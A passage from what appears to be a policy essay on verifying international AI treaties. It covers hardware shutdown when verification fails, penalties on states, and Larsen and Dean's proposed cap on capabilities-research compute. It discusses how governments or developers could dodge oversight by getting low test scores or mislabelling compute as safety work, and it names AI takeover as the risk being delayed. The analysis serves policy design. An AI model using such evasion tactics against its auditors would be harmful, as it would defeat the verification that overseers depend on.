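National protections for witnesses do little if the government itself ordered the low scores. A treaty could offer witnesses a confidential channel to the international body and a safe place to live abroad. Its inspectors should also be able to interview staff without company or government officials in the room.

### What a treaty can do to a state

A treaty body cannot easily fine a major power, because nobody can make the state pay. Making permission to train depend on adequate evidence is more practical. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that, under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, operators must switch off hardware when verification cannot provide assurance, even if nobody has proved a violation. Inspectors then check that the hardware stays off.

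An efficiency index could work the same way on a smaller scale. If a state refused an audit or withheld its developers' records, the treaty body would use the upper end of the range for M to calculate that state's cap. Other states could insist on running the tests themselves. If the dispute continued, they could stop selling AI chips to that state, provided they controlled the supply.

These measures still depend on other governments being willing to act, and a state that expects to lose a dispute may leave the treaty. So a modest automatic penalty is probably more useful than a severe one that needs a vote. The IMF took six years to censure Argentina over its false inflation figures, and Argentina had far less power than either of the two leading AI states.

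### Limiting research compute instead

A government could avoid capability scores by limiting the compute that companies use to improve AI. Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed such a limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project in November. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. It would use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. It would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

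In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. A limit would move much of the research share to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

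This approach would slow the growth of real efficiency, E, whereas an index has to keep up with it. How well it works depends on how much research needs compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so a limit would slow progress a lot. But the model assumes that better software alone could not keep accelerating progress, so it cannot show that a limit would still slow progress once AI does most of the research.

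Developers would have a reason to mislabel their work, though not to score badly on tests. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. They admit that they cannot define the category crisply and that there are many edge cases. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could be both a safety measure and a product improvement.

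If a company with a 15% limit passes off another 10% of its compute as safety work, it gets 25%, or 1.7 times its limit. On the reference curve used for the basket, hiding 2.2 points loosens a cap by the same factor. Mislabelling should be easier to detect than hidden points, because a tenth of a large company's chips would be running thousands of jobs that an auditor could sample. In a random sample of 100 jobs, weighted by chip time, about ten would have the wrong label. By contrast, a shortfall of 2.2 points is well within the normal differences between models.

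The auditor would still need to see the jobs and understand what they were for. The check that Anthropic dropped during METR's study covered how the company split its compute between capabilities and safety, which is close to the figure this policy would limit. Disclosure of that split would probably have to be compulsory before anyone could enforce a limit on it.
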